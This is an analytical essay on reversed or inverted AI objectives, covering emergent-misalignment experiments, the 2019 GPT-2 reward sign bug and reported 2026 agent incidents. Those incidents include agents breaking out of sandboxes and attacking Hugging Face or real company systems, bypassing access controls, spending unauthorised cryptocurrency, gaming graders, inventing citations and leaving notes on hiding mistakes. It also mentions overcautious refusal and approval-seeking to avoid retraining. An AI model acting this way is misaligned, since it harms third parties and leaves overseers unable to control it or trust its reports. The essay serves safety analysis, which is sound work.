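If an AI's values come as one bundle, developers have only one thing to get right. But an AI that would otherwise have ended up with nine good values and one bad one would instead get all ten right or all ten wrong, so complete reversal goes from practically impossible to as likely as any single error. Yudkowsky raised a version of this risk, suggesting that if developers train an AI not to improve itself and other pressures eventually overcome that training, it might turn evil in general "like a rebellious teenager".

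Yudkowsky didn't expect the bundle to last. He thought it reflected an early stage in which models memorise routes through a town instead of drawing a map. Mowshowitz similarly predicted that somewhat stronger models would be better at inferring that they should be malicious, while still stronger ones would work out that the training was only about code. The small changes in the newest models that Domingues and colleagues tested fit the second half of that prediction, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

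The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, gives a more guarded answer in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* It calls the finding a minor positive update but objects to relying on it. It argues that the direction inside the model probably represents something that usually accompanies goodness, such as respect for social consensus, rather than goodness itself. It cites Llama 2, an older chatbot that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that doing so would be unethical. It adds that a superintelligence that pushed the world as far as possible along such a direction would be unlikely to produce anything good.

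The second objection is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. If one light round of fine-tuning makes a model profess virtue and a different one makes it profess vice, the model is playing roles, and the mechanism that selects the role is what matters.

Both objections apply equally to the opposite end of the axis. If the model's "goodness" only approximates what people value, reversing it gives the opposite of the approximation. For example, an AI that reversed Llama 2's idea of ethics might be eager to gut fish. And if no concept firmly drives the model, neither does a concept of evil, which would explain why the misaligned models so often go back to being helpful. These points weaken the case for fearing −V in particular, at least until models pursue their concepts more consistently, though *If Anyone Builds It* doesn't draw this conclusion.

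### Inversion, caricature or incompetence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, asked whether GPT-4o was adopting the most salient character that fitted the training data, inverting its previous character, or doing something else. Some early commentators favoured inversion. They argued that OpenAI had taught the model to write secure code and not to recommend overdoses, so training it to do one forbidden thing taught it to do all of them.

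The later evidence is mostly against this. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and so had few prohibitions to invert. Mowshowitz points out that presumably nobody had taught GPT-4o to avoid the number 666, and that its neutral habits, such as acting as an assistant, did not reverse. He also proposes testing the idea directly by training a model never to say some harmless word, such as "Shibboleth", then training it on insecure code and seeing whether it starts saying the word all the time.

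A model with an inverted objective would also behave differently from the models in these experiments. It would be harmful nearly every time and would choose the most damaging response, even if another sounded worse. An inverted medical assistant, for example, would give calm, plausible advice that killed the patient. The models in these experiments instead announce their intentions. Mowshowitz describes their evil as unstrategic, with lies that aren't really meant to fool anyone, and Gemma's "harmful assistant" sometimes added that its cruel plans were only hypothetical.

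Within the field of their training data, though, models do come closer to inversion. Vetter and colleagues trained their models on an earlier team's datasets, which contain subtly harmful answers and exclude overtly harmful ones. A model that learns to imitate the subtly harmful answers from thousands of examples gives skillfully wrong advice in that field. Outside it, the model has no such examples to copy, so it improvises by imitating villains from fiction and the internet.

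Loss of competence explains only a little of the misbehaviour. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, training on bad answers lowered scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while matched training on good answers raised them by 0.1. For the four behaviours where a mistake could be counted as misbehaviour, larger losses of capability went with more misbehaviour, but the correlation never exceeded 0.27. Ministral, which scored worst, lost 6.7 points, so part of its result may be plain error. When Nadaf made a model harmful by steering alone, at least 98% of its answers were still coherent.

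Milder deterioration is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues scored answers separately for alignment with human values and for active harm. One model trained on risky financial advice averaged 34 out of 100 for alignment on ordinary user questions but 68 for harmlessness. Many of its answers were apparently poor but not dangerous, as one would expect from an assistant that has become careless.

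The broad behaviour is therefore best described as a caricature of a villain, mixed with some carelessness and much of the original assistant. A caricature needs a handful of directions, so it implies a higher effective dimension than inversion would. OpenAI's researchers ended up with ten directions, Nadaf used four for each field, and Gemma 2 contained at least three distinct villains. If these models had inverted V, good conduct would be close to one-dimensional, and any fault that reached it would risk reversing everything. If they had only lost competence, we would have learned nothing from the experiments about the dimension of objectives, and drift towards "unrelated" would remain the natural expectation.

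The damage one of these directions could do depends on how much of V lies along it. If the direction accounts for a share s of the variance in V, and a fault reverses it while leaving everything else intact, the correlation with V becomes 1 − 2s. That is zero when s is one half and −0.5 when s is three quarters. The 77.5% that Domingues and colleagues found for their first component comes from comparing models' susceptibility, so it isn't an estimate of s, though an s of that size would give a correlation of −0.55. Nobody has measured s for a chatbot, and it surely varies with the task. It should be high for a conversation with someone in despair, where kindness or cruelty matters most, and low for a question about drug doses, where a good answer depends mainly on knowing the dose.

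Even if a model's behavior varies along only a few dimensions, the good and bad ends aren't equally likely. Normal training includes thousands of good examples, which push the model towards the good end. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. When they trained on human-written data instead of synthetic bad advice, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Reaching the bad end usually takes consistently bad data. Scattered mistakes aren't consistent in this way, but the errors caused by a reversed label or a grader with the wrong sign are.

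## Sign errors and other failures in real systems

The best-known case of an accidentally reversed objective occurred in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book excerpts in a "positive and happy" way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports that a code change introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. The trained model wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

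### One minus sign or two

Labellers had read excerpts with four possible continuations each and picked the happiest, and a reward model had learned to predict their choices. The language model was then supposed to maximise

$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho},$$

where r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is the KL penalty, written for a single continuation.

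A stray minus sign can fall on all of R or on r alone. The table shows the ideal result of training in each case, with invented scores and β set to 0.5:

| Continuation | Original probability | r | Correct code | All of R negated | Only r negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 1 | 76% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 69% | 0 | 24% | 0% | 2% |
| Sexually explicit | 1% | −4 | about 0% | 0% | 98% |
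| Gibberish | one in a trillion | −5 | about 0% | 100% | about 0% |

If the error negates all of R, training maximises −r + β log(π/ρ). The penalty becomes a bonus for writing what the original model would never have written, and gibberish gets the largest bonus. If the error negates only r, training maximises −r − β log(π/ρ). The penalty still works, so the model learns to write the worst-rated text that the original model might plausibly have produced.

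Ziegler and colleagues say that flipping the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This fits the outcome if the bug negated all of R and separately reversed the penalty inside it, because the two sign changes on the penalty would cancel and leave only r reversed.

A single error can have the same effect as this accident, which makes the outcome less of a coincidence than it may seem. The software computes the reward r before it subtracts the penalty, so swapping the labels or negating the reward model's output reverses r and leaves the penalty unchanged. The effect depends more on where an error occurs than on how many errors there are.

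The penalty also kept the reversed model's text readable. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on a similar task without the penalty but with the correct reward sign, it produced text such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". The penalty limits the damage from a slightly wrong reward, but it makes a reversed reward more harmful because the model's output stays readable.

The model wrote explicit text rather than, say, tragic scenes because the labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The bug reversed their ratings, which were a proxy for happiness, and the text they rated lowest was not the opposite of happy text.

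The penalty could have allowed explicit text after any opening if the faulty run used the same setting as the paper's sentiment experiments, in which the software adjusted β to keep the KL divergence at about 10. Confining a model to one kind of text produces a divergence of ln(1/p), where p is how often the original model wrote that kind. At a divergence of 10, a model can therefore write nothing except a kind of text that the original produced once in 22,000 continuations.

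The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run, just as any Toyota worker can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord. This would work when labellers see the model's output during training, as they did in some of these experiments. If nobody can halt the run, honest labelling makes the problem worse, because each low rating teaches the reward model more precisely what people dislike, and the reversed objective pushes the language model towards it.

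OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post on the same work, calls the bug remarkable because it produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was maximally bad only by the labellers' ratings, and it consisted of a couple of dozen tokens of fiction. But the case bears on the argument that a reversed AI would behave randomly unless it had a near-perfect grasp of human values. This reward model was crude, and its labellers agreed on the best of four continuations only about 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Reversing it still produced something recognisably bad. A better grasp of values would have made the harm more skilful, but wasn't necessary for some harm to occur.

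People can also reverse an objective on purpose. A drug-discovery team inverted the toxicity objective of its molecule-designing software to demonstrate the risk of misuse.

### A reversed score in a public dataset

The other well-documented accident affected data instead of code. UltraFeedback is a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, in which GPT-4 gave every answer a written critique and a score. In 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the preferred answers by score and found that some at the top had highly negative critiques but the highest possible score, 10. Argilla first found hundreds of these, then traced the problem to about 2,000 examples. The data used to train Zephyr, a popular open chatbot, contained the same scores.

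An answer with a score of 10 nearly always wins its comparison. If each faulty score gave one prompt's comparison the wrong winner, about 3% of the comparisons were wrong. By the formula for swapped labels, 94% of the training signal remains. A whole ranking reverses only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

This estimate treats the errors as random, but the fault specifically affected terrible answers. A reward model could in principle have learned that poor answers are bad and terrible ones are excellent. This was unlikely to matter much, because all the other comparisons still rewarded accuracy and relevance, and a reward model can still judge those qualities in terrible answers. A chatbot that already writes decent answers also rarely produces a terrible one for training to reinforce. The result would probably be a slightly worse chatbot, which is hard to notice unless someone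 trains a second one on clean data.

Argilla stopped using the overall score. It built new preference labels from the dataset's ratings of individual qualities and trained its model, Notus, on those labels.

The two accidents differ most in how long they lasted. The complete reversal in 2019 lasted only one training run, because anyone who read a sample could see it. The partial one was still there when the dataset was published and at least one widely used model was trained, and someone found it only by looking at the few examples where the score was most wrong. If an inverted objective ever reaches the public by accident, the inversion is therefore much more likely to be partial than complete.

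### Graders that pay for cheating

Developers described similar reward faults in 2026, in which the signal is right on most inputs but wrong on impossible tasks. For example, a developer might accidentally give a model a programming problem with no solution. The model should say that the problem can't be solved, but a program that checks for a finished solution gives no reward for that answer. The model can then earn a reward only by cheating in a way the checker doesn't detect.

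If the checker accepts no honest admissions of failure and a tenth of the cheats, its Youden's index on impossible tasks is −0.1, even though it may be nearly perfect on ordinary tasks. The slightly inverted checker that destroyed a small model's programming ability had the same index.

There is some evidence that this happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, many of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible, and that the training had then reinforced it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more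 rogue AI incidents* (2026), gives the same explanation: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway".

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has more direct evidence. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack around a task that no model could complete honestly. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. Rewarding cheating on tasks can therefore produce an agent that attacks a third party, although the attack was still a way to complete the task.

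### Telling a reckless agent from a malicious one

Breaking into a company's computers is harmful whatever the motive, so the harm alone doesn't reveal an agent's objective. How the agent responds to learning that the harm is real is a better test. An agent with the intended objective should stop, one whose objective is unrelated to human welfare should carry on as before, and one with the opposite objective should try harder.

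*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, comes close to applying this test. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. To find out why the models broke in, Anthropic restarted models from points partway through the incidents, with altered evidence.

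Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When given clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case, because it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Stronger hints that they were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped on its own when it realised that its victims were real, but that may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

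These responses range from a shift in the right direction to almost no shift, and none suggests a model that wanted real victims. Over a fairly wide range of evidence, Mythos 5 behaved much like an agent indifferent to harm. Anthropic attributes this behavior to recklessness in pursuing the task and a bias towards evidence that justified continuing, and it found no goals beyond the assigned task.

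Anthropic later recreated the exercise in a simulation with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 did not write in any of its harmful runs that it believed both the systems and the people in them were real. Anthropic suspects that the model had convinced itself that they weren't, as it probably had in the real incident. Even so, a malicious agent would not need to convince itself of this before causing harm.

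The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a different motive. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research visited OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers the test asked for, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them.

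The scorer made no such check. OpenAI points out that some agents continued for days after finding the right answer, although this did not improve their scores. Because these were evaluations rather than training, a better score would not have changed the models either. The agents seem to have pursued the score for its own sake, or out of a habit left over from training.

OpenAI describes a few agents that seem to have stopped considering what would help with their own task and instead gathered access and information for the group. Others refused to join, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. The same model could evidently take different sides depending on what it had read, which complicates any attempt to give it a single objective.

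### Models that follow the grader

A reward-seeking model adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, the model looks the same as an aligned one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed the grader rewards.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on made-up documents. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other read the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

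| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

Both versions broke the promise less often in the first column, where it was the leadership that wanted the task finished. An aligned model would have broken it more often there. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version also broke the promise nearly 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so by default it behaved as if finishing was what counted. In a separate test on coding style, training that rewarded cheating raised another model's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

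Reward-seeking matters for inversion because a reward-seeker's objective has the same correlation with V as its grader has, or as the model believes its grader has. In a small example from the same paper, a user asked for an odd number, but the surrounding data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number. This reversal came from the grader and required no fault in the model's own training code. The researchers picked the example because it was striking, so it isn't evidence of how often such reversals happen.

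The agent that followed any partner, good or bad, had the same weakness, but a reward-seeker's behaviour can reverse through a change of belief alone. If a medical assistant of this kind came to believe that its grader rewarded fatal advice, it might give such advice as skilfully as it had given good advice, without any retraining. If it saw no grader, it would have nothing to guide its behaviour, which is closer to the unrelated case. Ordinary sign errors have to occur before or during training, whereas a reward-seeker remains exposed to them for as long as it is in use.

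The result is limited because developers normally add safety training before they release a model, and because the effect varied between tests. Højmark and colleagues also think their documents made honesty more prominent in general, which could explain why both early copies broke fewer promises than the original model.

### Sorting the behaviour

OpenAI has published a series of smaller cases as well. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the first batch, which includes invented figures, an invented citation and notes in which a model told its future self to hide mistakes. In the October batch, one agent got round a government website's access controls to download hospital data, and another spent cryptocurrency that nobody had given it. Both had questioned in their written reasoning whether this was acceptable. With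 the larger incidents, they sort roughly as follows:

| Behaviour | Likely objective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models attack real systems in security exercises | Over-pursuit of the task | They stayed on the exercise |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Reward-seeking | They wanted to satisfy the scorer |
| An agent downloads blocked hospital data | Over-pursuit of the task | The data served its research |
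| An agent spends someone else's cryptocurrency | Over-pursuit of the task | The payment completed its task |
| Models invent figures or a citation | Probably reward-seeking | The answer only had to look complete |
| A model leaves notes on hiding mistakes | Probably reward-seeking | The notes protect how others judge it |
| A model leaves notes rejecting subservience | Unrelated or unclear | The notes serve neither task nor score |
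| Late o3 versions break promises | Reward-seeking | The choice follows the supposed grader |

The notes about subservience are the weakest example of a model acquiring the opposite of its intended objective. They appeared 27 times during the training of an unreleased model, which wrote to itself that it didn't answer to companies or governments and should feel "no obligation to be subservient". A wish for independence isn't the opposite of helping people, and the model may only have been playing a role it had picked up from its training text.

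None of the cases in the table looks like an inverted objective. An agent with an inverted objective and access to a company's systems would presumably have destroyed as much as it could, whereas these agents mostly took what they thought would help. Most of the cases are also far from a random objective, because the agents were trying to do something closely connected with what their developers had asked for and ignored nearly everything else. They resemble the agent in the budget example that maximised one good at the expense of the others, and they count against the intuition that an AI that misses its intended objective ends up with a nearly unrelated one.

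The sorting depends on behaviour and written reasoning, both of which can mislead. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. Their test can't distinguish the two while a grader is present, so a model with a hidden inverted aim and enough foresight would appear in the table as a reward-seeker. There is no evidence of such a model here, but the lack of openly inverted behaviour is weaker evidence against capable inverted agents than against less capable ones.

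### What goes unreported

Companies choose which incidents to publish. OpenAI's disclosure framework is voluntary, and the company admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as Forlini reports. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases. Most were from May or June, and OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* covers a case that outside researchers made public first, in which agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others it had already shared. Leaving out similar incidents is a reasonable way to choose examples, but it means that the total number of incidents can't be counted from the published cases.

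METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the closest thing to a full count, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. METR chose 18 of the 44 as the most interesting cases from its own evaluations, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It scores each incident for overreach and deception but not for what the agent was trying to achieve, so the scores can't be used to distinguish a reckless agent from one pursuing the opposite of its intended objective. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produced them.

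An agent's motive also affects whether anyone notices the incident. Mowshowitz observes that most of the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test environments did so to report that they had finished their work. This is less reassuring than it seems, because an agent with a different motive would have had no reason to announce its escape.

Published reports may misrepresent how often sign errors happen. A developer whose model starts producing gibberish or obscenities fixes the code and restarts training, and has little reason to write a paper about it. The 2019 bug is public only because the researchers included a page of lessons learned. But a model that turns maximally bad overnight makes a better story than one that fails to improve, so reversals may be over-represented among the bugs that do become public. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is.

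Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't give a failure rate without the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic is unusual in reporting such a number, but the rate depends almost entirely on which situations are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents, or one in 120 million. Its first search covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a security test, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. In the simulation with an impossible task and ambiguous surroundings, Mythos 5 did severe harm in most runs. The larger search also began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that quietly gave people bad advice.

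Nobody publishes how many training runs developers start, how many contain a reversed sign at some stage, or how many of those errors someone catches, so we can't calculate how often sign errors occur. The forum users who tried to estimate the risk of a catastrophic sign error after the 2019 bug were working from one vivid example.

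## Expert estimates of a catastrophic sign error

There is no count of sign errors, so any estimate of their probability has to rely on judgement. Only a few writers have considered what would happen if an advanced AI's objective changed sign, and in 2020 some forum users estimated how likely this was. Their estimates are worth little as measurements because nobody can check them against a record of outcomes. The reasons behind the estimates are more useful, since most depend on assumptions about how developers build AI, which we can compare with current practice.

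### Keeping away from the worst outcomes

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the design of an advanced AI should be far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He called this the principle of separation from hyperexistential risk. An AI that contains an exact representation of V violates the principle because it is one minus sign away from an AI that maximises −V. It is also easier to blackmail, since its values determine which threat would be most effective against it.

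Yudkowsky doesn't ask designers to keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes, because he thinks an AI powerful enough to save the world is always a small change away from one that destroys it. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 correctly is similarly close to one that answers −34, and people simply try to prevent the error. But he argues that most simple objectives would only kill us, while a fate worse than death requires an AI that singles out particular terrible states. He therefore agrees with the common intuition that inversion is a small target, and concludes that designers should stay well clear of it because doing so is easy and even a tiny chance of inversion is too much.

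One apparent fix is to add a decoy, W, to the objective:

$$U = V + W.$$

W gives an enormous penalty to something harmless that would otherwise never exist, such as a sheet of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it. While the sign is correct, W has almost no effect on what the AI does. If a fault reverses the sign of all of U, the AI fills the universe with these sheets of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips.

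Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because a capable AI would realise that the only likely cause of the paper it wants to prevent is W itself. By its own standards, it should then leave W out of any successor it builds, which would remove the protection. A possible fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, and to weight it so that the AI puts only a little effort into preventing it.

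Anirandis, the forum user who started the 2020 discussion, noticed another problem with the decoy, which is that it works only if the fault reverses the whole objective. If the fault reverses only V, the AI maximises −V + W, so it avoids the paper and still pursues the worst outcome. The 2019 bug at OpenAI had a similar effect, reversing the reward but leaving the KL penalty working.

Anirandis also quotes a neater idea from Stuart Armstrong, who had helped to prove that behaviour can't reveal the sign of an agent's goals. The AI maximises X times U, where U is the intended utility, scaled from 0 to 1, and X is a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1, such as a switch. If a fault reverses the sign of the product, the AI sets the switch to −1 and still makes U as high as possible. The trick would fail if the preference labels were swapped, though, because a score between 0 and 1 learned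 from those labels would be roughly 1 − U. The AI would then maximise X(1 − U) by setting the switch to 1 and making U as low as possible.

Yudkowsky proposes leaving the worst outcomes out of the objective. His proposed AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators have approved. It needs no description of what is worse than death, so reversing its objective wouldn't direct it toward such outcomes. In the budget example, this means leaving harm out of the objective, so that a reversed agent brings V down to zero and has no reason to go further. It follows that developers shouldn't try to teach an early advanced AI everything people value. Yudkowsky thinks learning from human labels might still be acceptable if the labellers gave death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. The drawback is that a correctly working AI would then have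 no reason to prefer a quick death to prolonged torture.

### The near-miss argument

Brian Tomasik's essay on the website Reducing Suffering applies similar reasoning to alignment research as a whole. He calls an AI whose values are almost but not quite right a "near miss", and describes two cases. In SignFlip, an AI with a perfect representation of human values minimises them across every galaxy it can reach. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe depression or schizophrenia. This would produce far less suffering than SignFlip for the same resources, because the AI isn't trying to cause suffering.

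Tomasik's real-life example of a sign error is an email from 2016. An aide to John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a security warning that appeared to come from Google. The staffer who replied called it "a legitimate email" but had meant to type "illegitimate", and the hackers got in. Either a correct reply or gibberish would have been harmless.

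According to Tomasik, the risk of a near miss rises and then falls as alignment research progresses. The risk is close to zero with no research, because the AI's goal is something like making paperclips, far from human values, and close to zero with perfect research, because its goal matches those values exactly. It peaks somewhere in between, so a little more research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on. The claims about the two ends are plausible, but the argument doesn't establish the peak's height or position. Tomasik also suggests human values plus random noise as a crude model of a near-miss AI. In many dimensions, random noise almost never reverses V, so the model fits MisconfiguredMinds better than SignFlip.

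He then calculates how likely SignFlip would have to be before teaching an AI to oppose suffering did more harm than good. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. If S is the maximum, values that oppose suffering can prevent at most S/1,000,000. If the sign flips with probability p, the expected suffering created is pS. The expected harm therefore exceeds the benefit whenever p is above about one in a million.

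That threshold just restates the assumption. If the default were a thousandth of the maximum, the threshold would be one in a thousand. The result also depends on caring only about suffering. Tomasik points out that someone who wants to create something rare, such as happiness, has little to lose from a flip and much to gain from success. If someone values the default at zero and thinks the best future is as good as the worst is bad, a chance of success is worth taking unless a flip is at least as likely. If they think the worst future is a thousand times as bad as the best is good, the threshold is about one flip per thousand successes. Much of the disagreement about whether sign errors matter is therefore about ethics, and better estimates of p wouldn't settle it.

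In SignFlip, the more completely the AI's intended objective captures what people care about, the worse the outcome. Persuading people to care about insects, for example, would lead the AI to torment insects too. Tomasik notes that an AI built to value only happiness would be safer in this scenario, because its opposite would prevent happiness without seeking torture.

Tomasik is unsure about all of this. He suspects that concern for suffering does good overall, at least among people who can research such questions, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI. He also doesn't think it's obvious that near misses cause more suffering in total than other outcomes. A paperclip-maximizing AI might simulate minds in agony because the computation was useful, while the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid the worst torture. He thinks SignFlip and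 more realistic variants of it could be bad enough to outweigh these considerations even at a low probability, but says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

### Two numbers from a forum

In the 2020 discussion, Anirandis asked whether anyone could still call the probability of such a catastrophe very small. The less worried participants thought people would turn a reversed system off long before it could stop them. One of them put the chance at under one in a million that a "blank-slate" AI, which starts out knowing nothing and learns from the negative of the intended objective, would kill everyone before anyone noticed. In this participant's experience, a system trained with this mistake usually fails to learn at all.

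Another participant first estimated the risk at around 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, but lowered this to about 1 in 30,000 after reading the other side's argument. The worried participants didn't go lower because they thought an important AI might learn faster than people expect, its developers might be grossly negligent, or it might never pass through a stage of being both misaligned and too stupid to hide it. One also pointed out that the error had already happened at a major AI company, and guessed that greater vigilance would reduce the risk only about tenfold.

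The two figures differ by a factor of about thirty, and the gap is wider on a like-for-like comparison. The lower figure is the probability that the system would kill everyone before anyone noticed, given that a sign error has occurred. The higher figure is the probability of the whole catastrophe, including the chance that the error occurs in the first place.

The lower figure also partly reflects discomfort with very small probabilities, which the person who gave it cited as the reason for not going lower. A reply on the same side put the probability that a mugger who claims to be God is telling the truth at one in a million, and added that the right response is still not to pay him. It is hard to make a million such statements and be wrong about only one. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the risk is as high as one in a million, and it can't usefully be compared with Tomasik's threshold,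 which happens to be the same number.

Both sides expected sign errors to happen again. One sceptic said so outright but doubted that the next one would have much effect on the world. The worried side thought an extra hour or so of reading the code could prevent such errors with little effort. A sceptic replied that lobbying machine-learning researchers about it would mostly convince them that people who worry about AI are crazy.

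Anirandis later came to think that developers would almost certainly catch a full reversal before release, and began to worry about errors introduced afterward. The writer Gwern had given an example in which a programmer changes the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database without updating all the software that reads it. A system that keeps learning while in use then starts working against its own target, and checks before release would not help.

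### Multiplying the factors

A catastrophe of this kind needs four things to go wrong together. In the table, each probability assumes that everything above it has already happened. The values are invented, and apply to one advanced system:

| What has to happen | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| A sign error reverses the main training signal | 1 in 100 |
| Everything else stays intact, so the system competently pursues −V | 1 in 10 |
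| The system is capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 1 in 10 |
| Nobody notices and stops it in time | 1 in 1,000 |
| All four | 1 in 10 million |

The 2019 bug is some evidence about the first two rows, since the sign flipped and the model still wrote fluently, but it fell far short of satisfying the third.

In *All of Dach's Comments + Replies*, a commenter called Dach argues for keeping the second probability low, because AI software would have many signs that could flip and most of the flips would disable the system or give it an unrelated goal. For example, developers often add a bonus for trying new strategies. If its sign were reversed, the AI would avoid anything new, probably including any strategy for keeping people from switching it off. Dach compares this with a forum that ranks comments by votes. Reversing the order puts the worst comments on top, but reversing the effect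 of an upvote brings up comments that nobody has voted on. Anirandis replied, correctly, that the GPT-2 bug had flipped the reward without disabling anything. This doesn't contradict Dach's claim, which was about the whole range of possible sign errors.

The last row, the chance that nobody notices, affects the result most, accounting for three of the seven powers of ten. It is also the hardest to estimate. If it were 1 in 10, the product would be 1 in 100,000, and if it were 1 in 100,000, the product would be 1 in a billion. Most of the argument in 2020 was also about this row.

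Averages are misleading when uncertainty is this wide. Bates makes this point about forecasts of AI catastrophe in general in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Suppose the chance that nobody notices is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 30, nearly all of it from the most pessimistic case. The average for the whole product is then about 1 in 300,000, over thirty times the middle estimate. The middle estimate is the better guide to what kind of world we probably live in, but deciding how much to spend on prevention still requires the average, however fragile it is.

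The number of systems and the dependence between the factors can each also change the answer by orders of magnitude. A thousand systems with independent risks of 1 in 10 million have a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000, and the 2020 estimates don't specify whether they are for one system or all of them. The factors are dependent because a more capable system is better at hiding a reversed objective, which makes experience with weak systems a poor basis for estimating the last row. Multiplying a probability based on easily caught bugs by the chance of a very capable AI would give a number that is much too low.

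### The 2020 assumptions today

The estimate of under one in a million was for an AI that starts out knowing nothing. But OpenAI had already started from a pretrained model when it trained GPT-2 to write happy text, and developers now fine-tune chatbots from pretrained models too. The same participant conceded that a sign error seemed possible in a system that already knows a great deal about the world before it receives a goal. They were imagining a goal written as a program and taken literally, though, and seriously doubted that AI would develop that way.

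Current practice falls between these two pictures. The model acquires knowledge first, but nobody inserts the goal as a formula. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* points out that people can now describe what they want in ordinary language, and that models such as Claude are good at working out what they mean. This helps protect against errors in instructions. A good model that read the exchange about Podesta's email might well ask whether "legitimate" was a typo. It helps much less against a reversed reward, because the training algorithm uses the reward to make some answers more likely than others and doesn't give it to the model as a request to interpret.

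A pretrained model can also learn from a reversed signal. OpenAI's o3-mini became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded inaccurate advice. This is much less than competently pursuing −V, but it makes the table's 1 in 10 harder to defend as a safely high guess.

Yudkowsky's remedy has also become difficult to follow exactly. Human writing describes terrible atrocities, so developers can't keep the worst outcomes out of the knowledge of a model trained on it. They can only keep those outcomes out of its objective, and even that conflicts with ordinary safety training, which teaches reward models to recognise harm.

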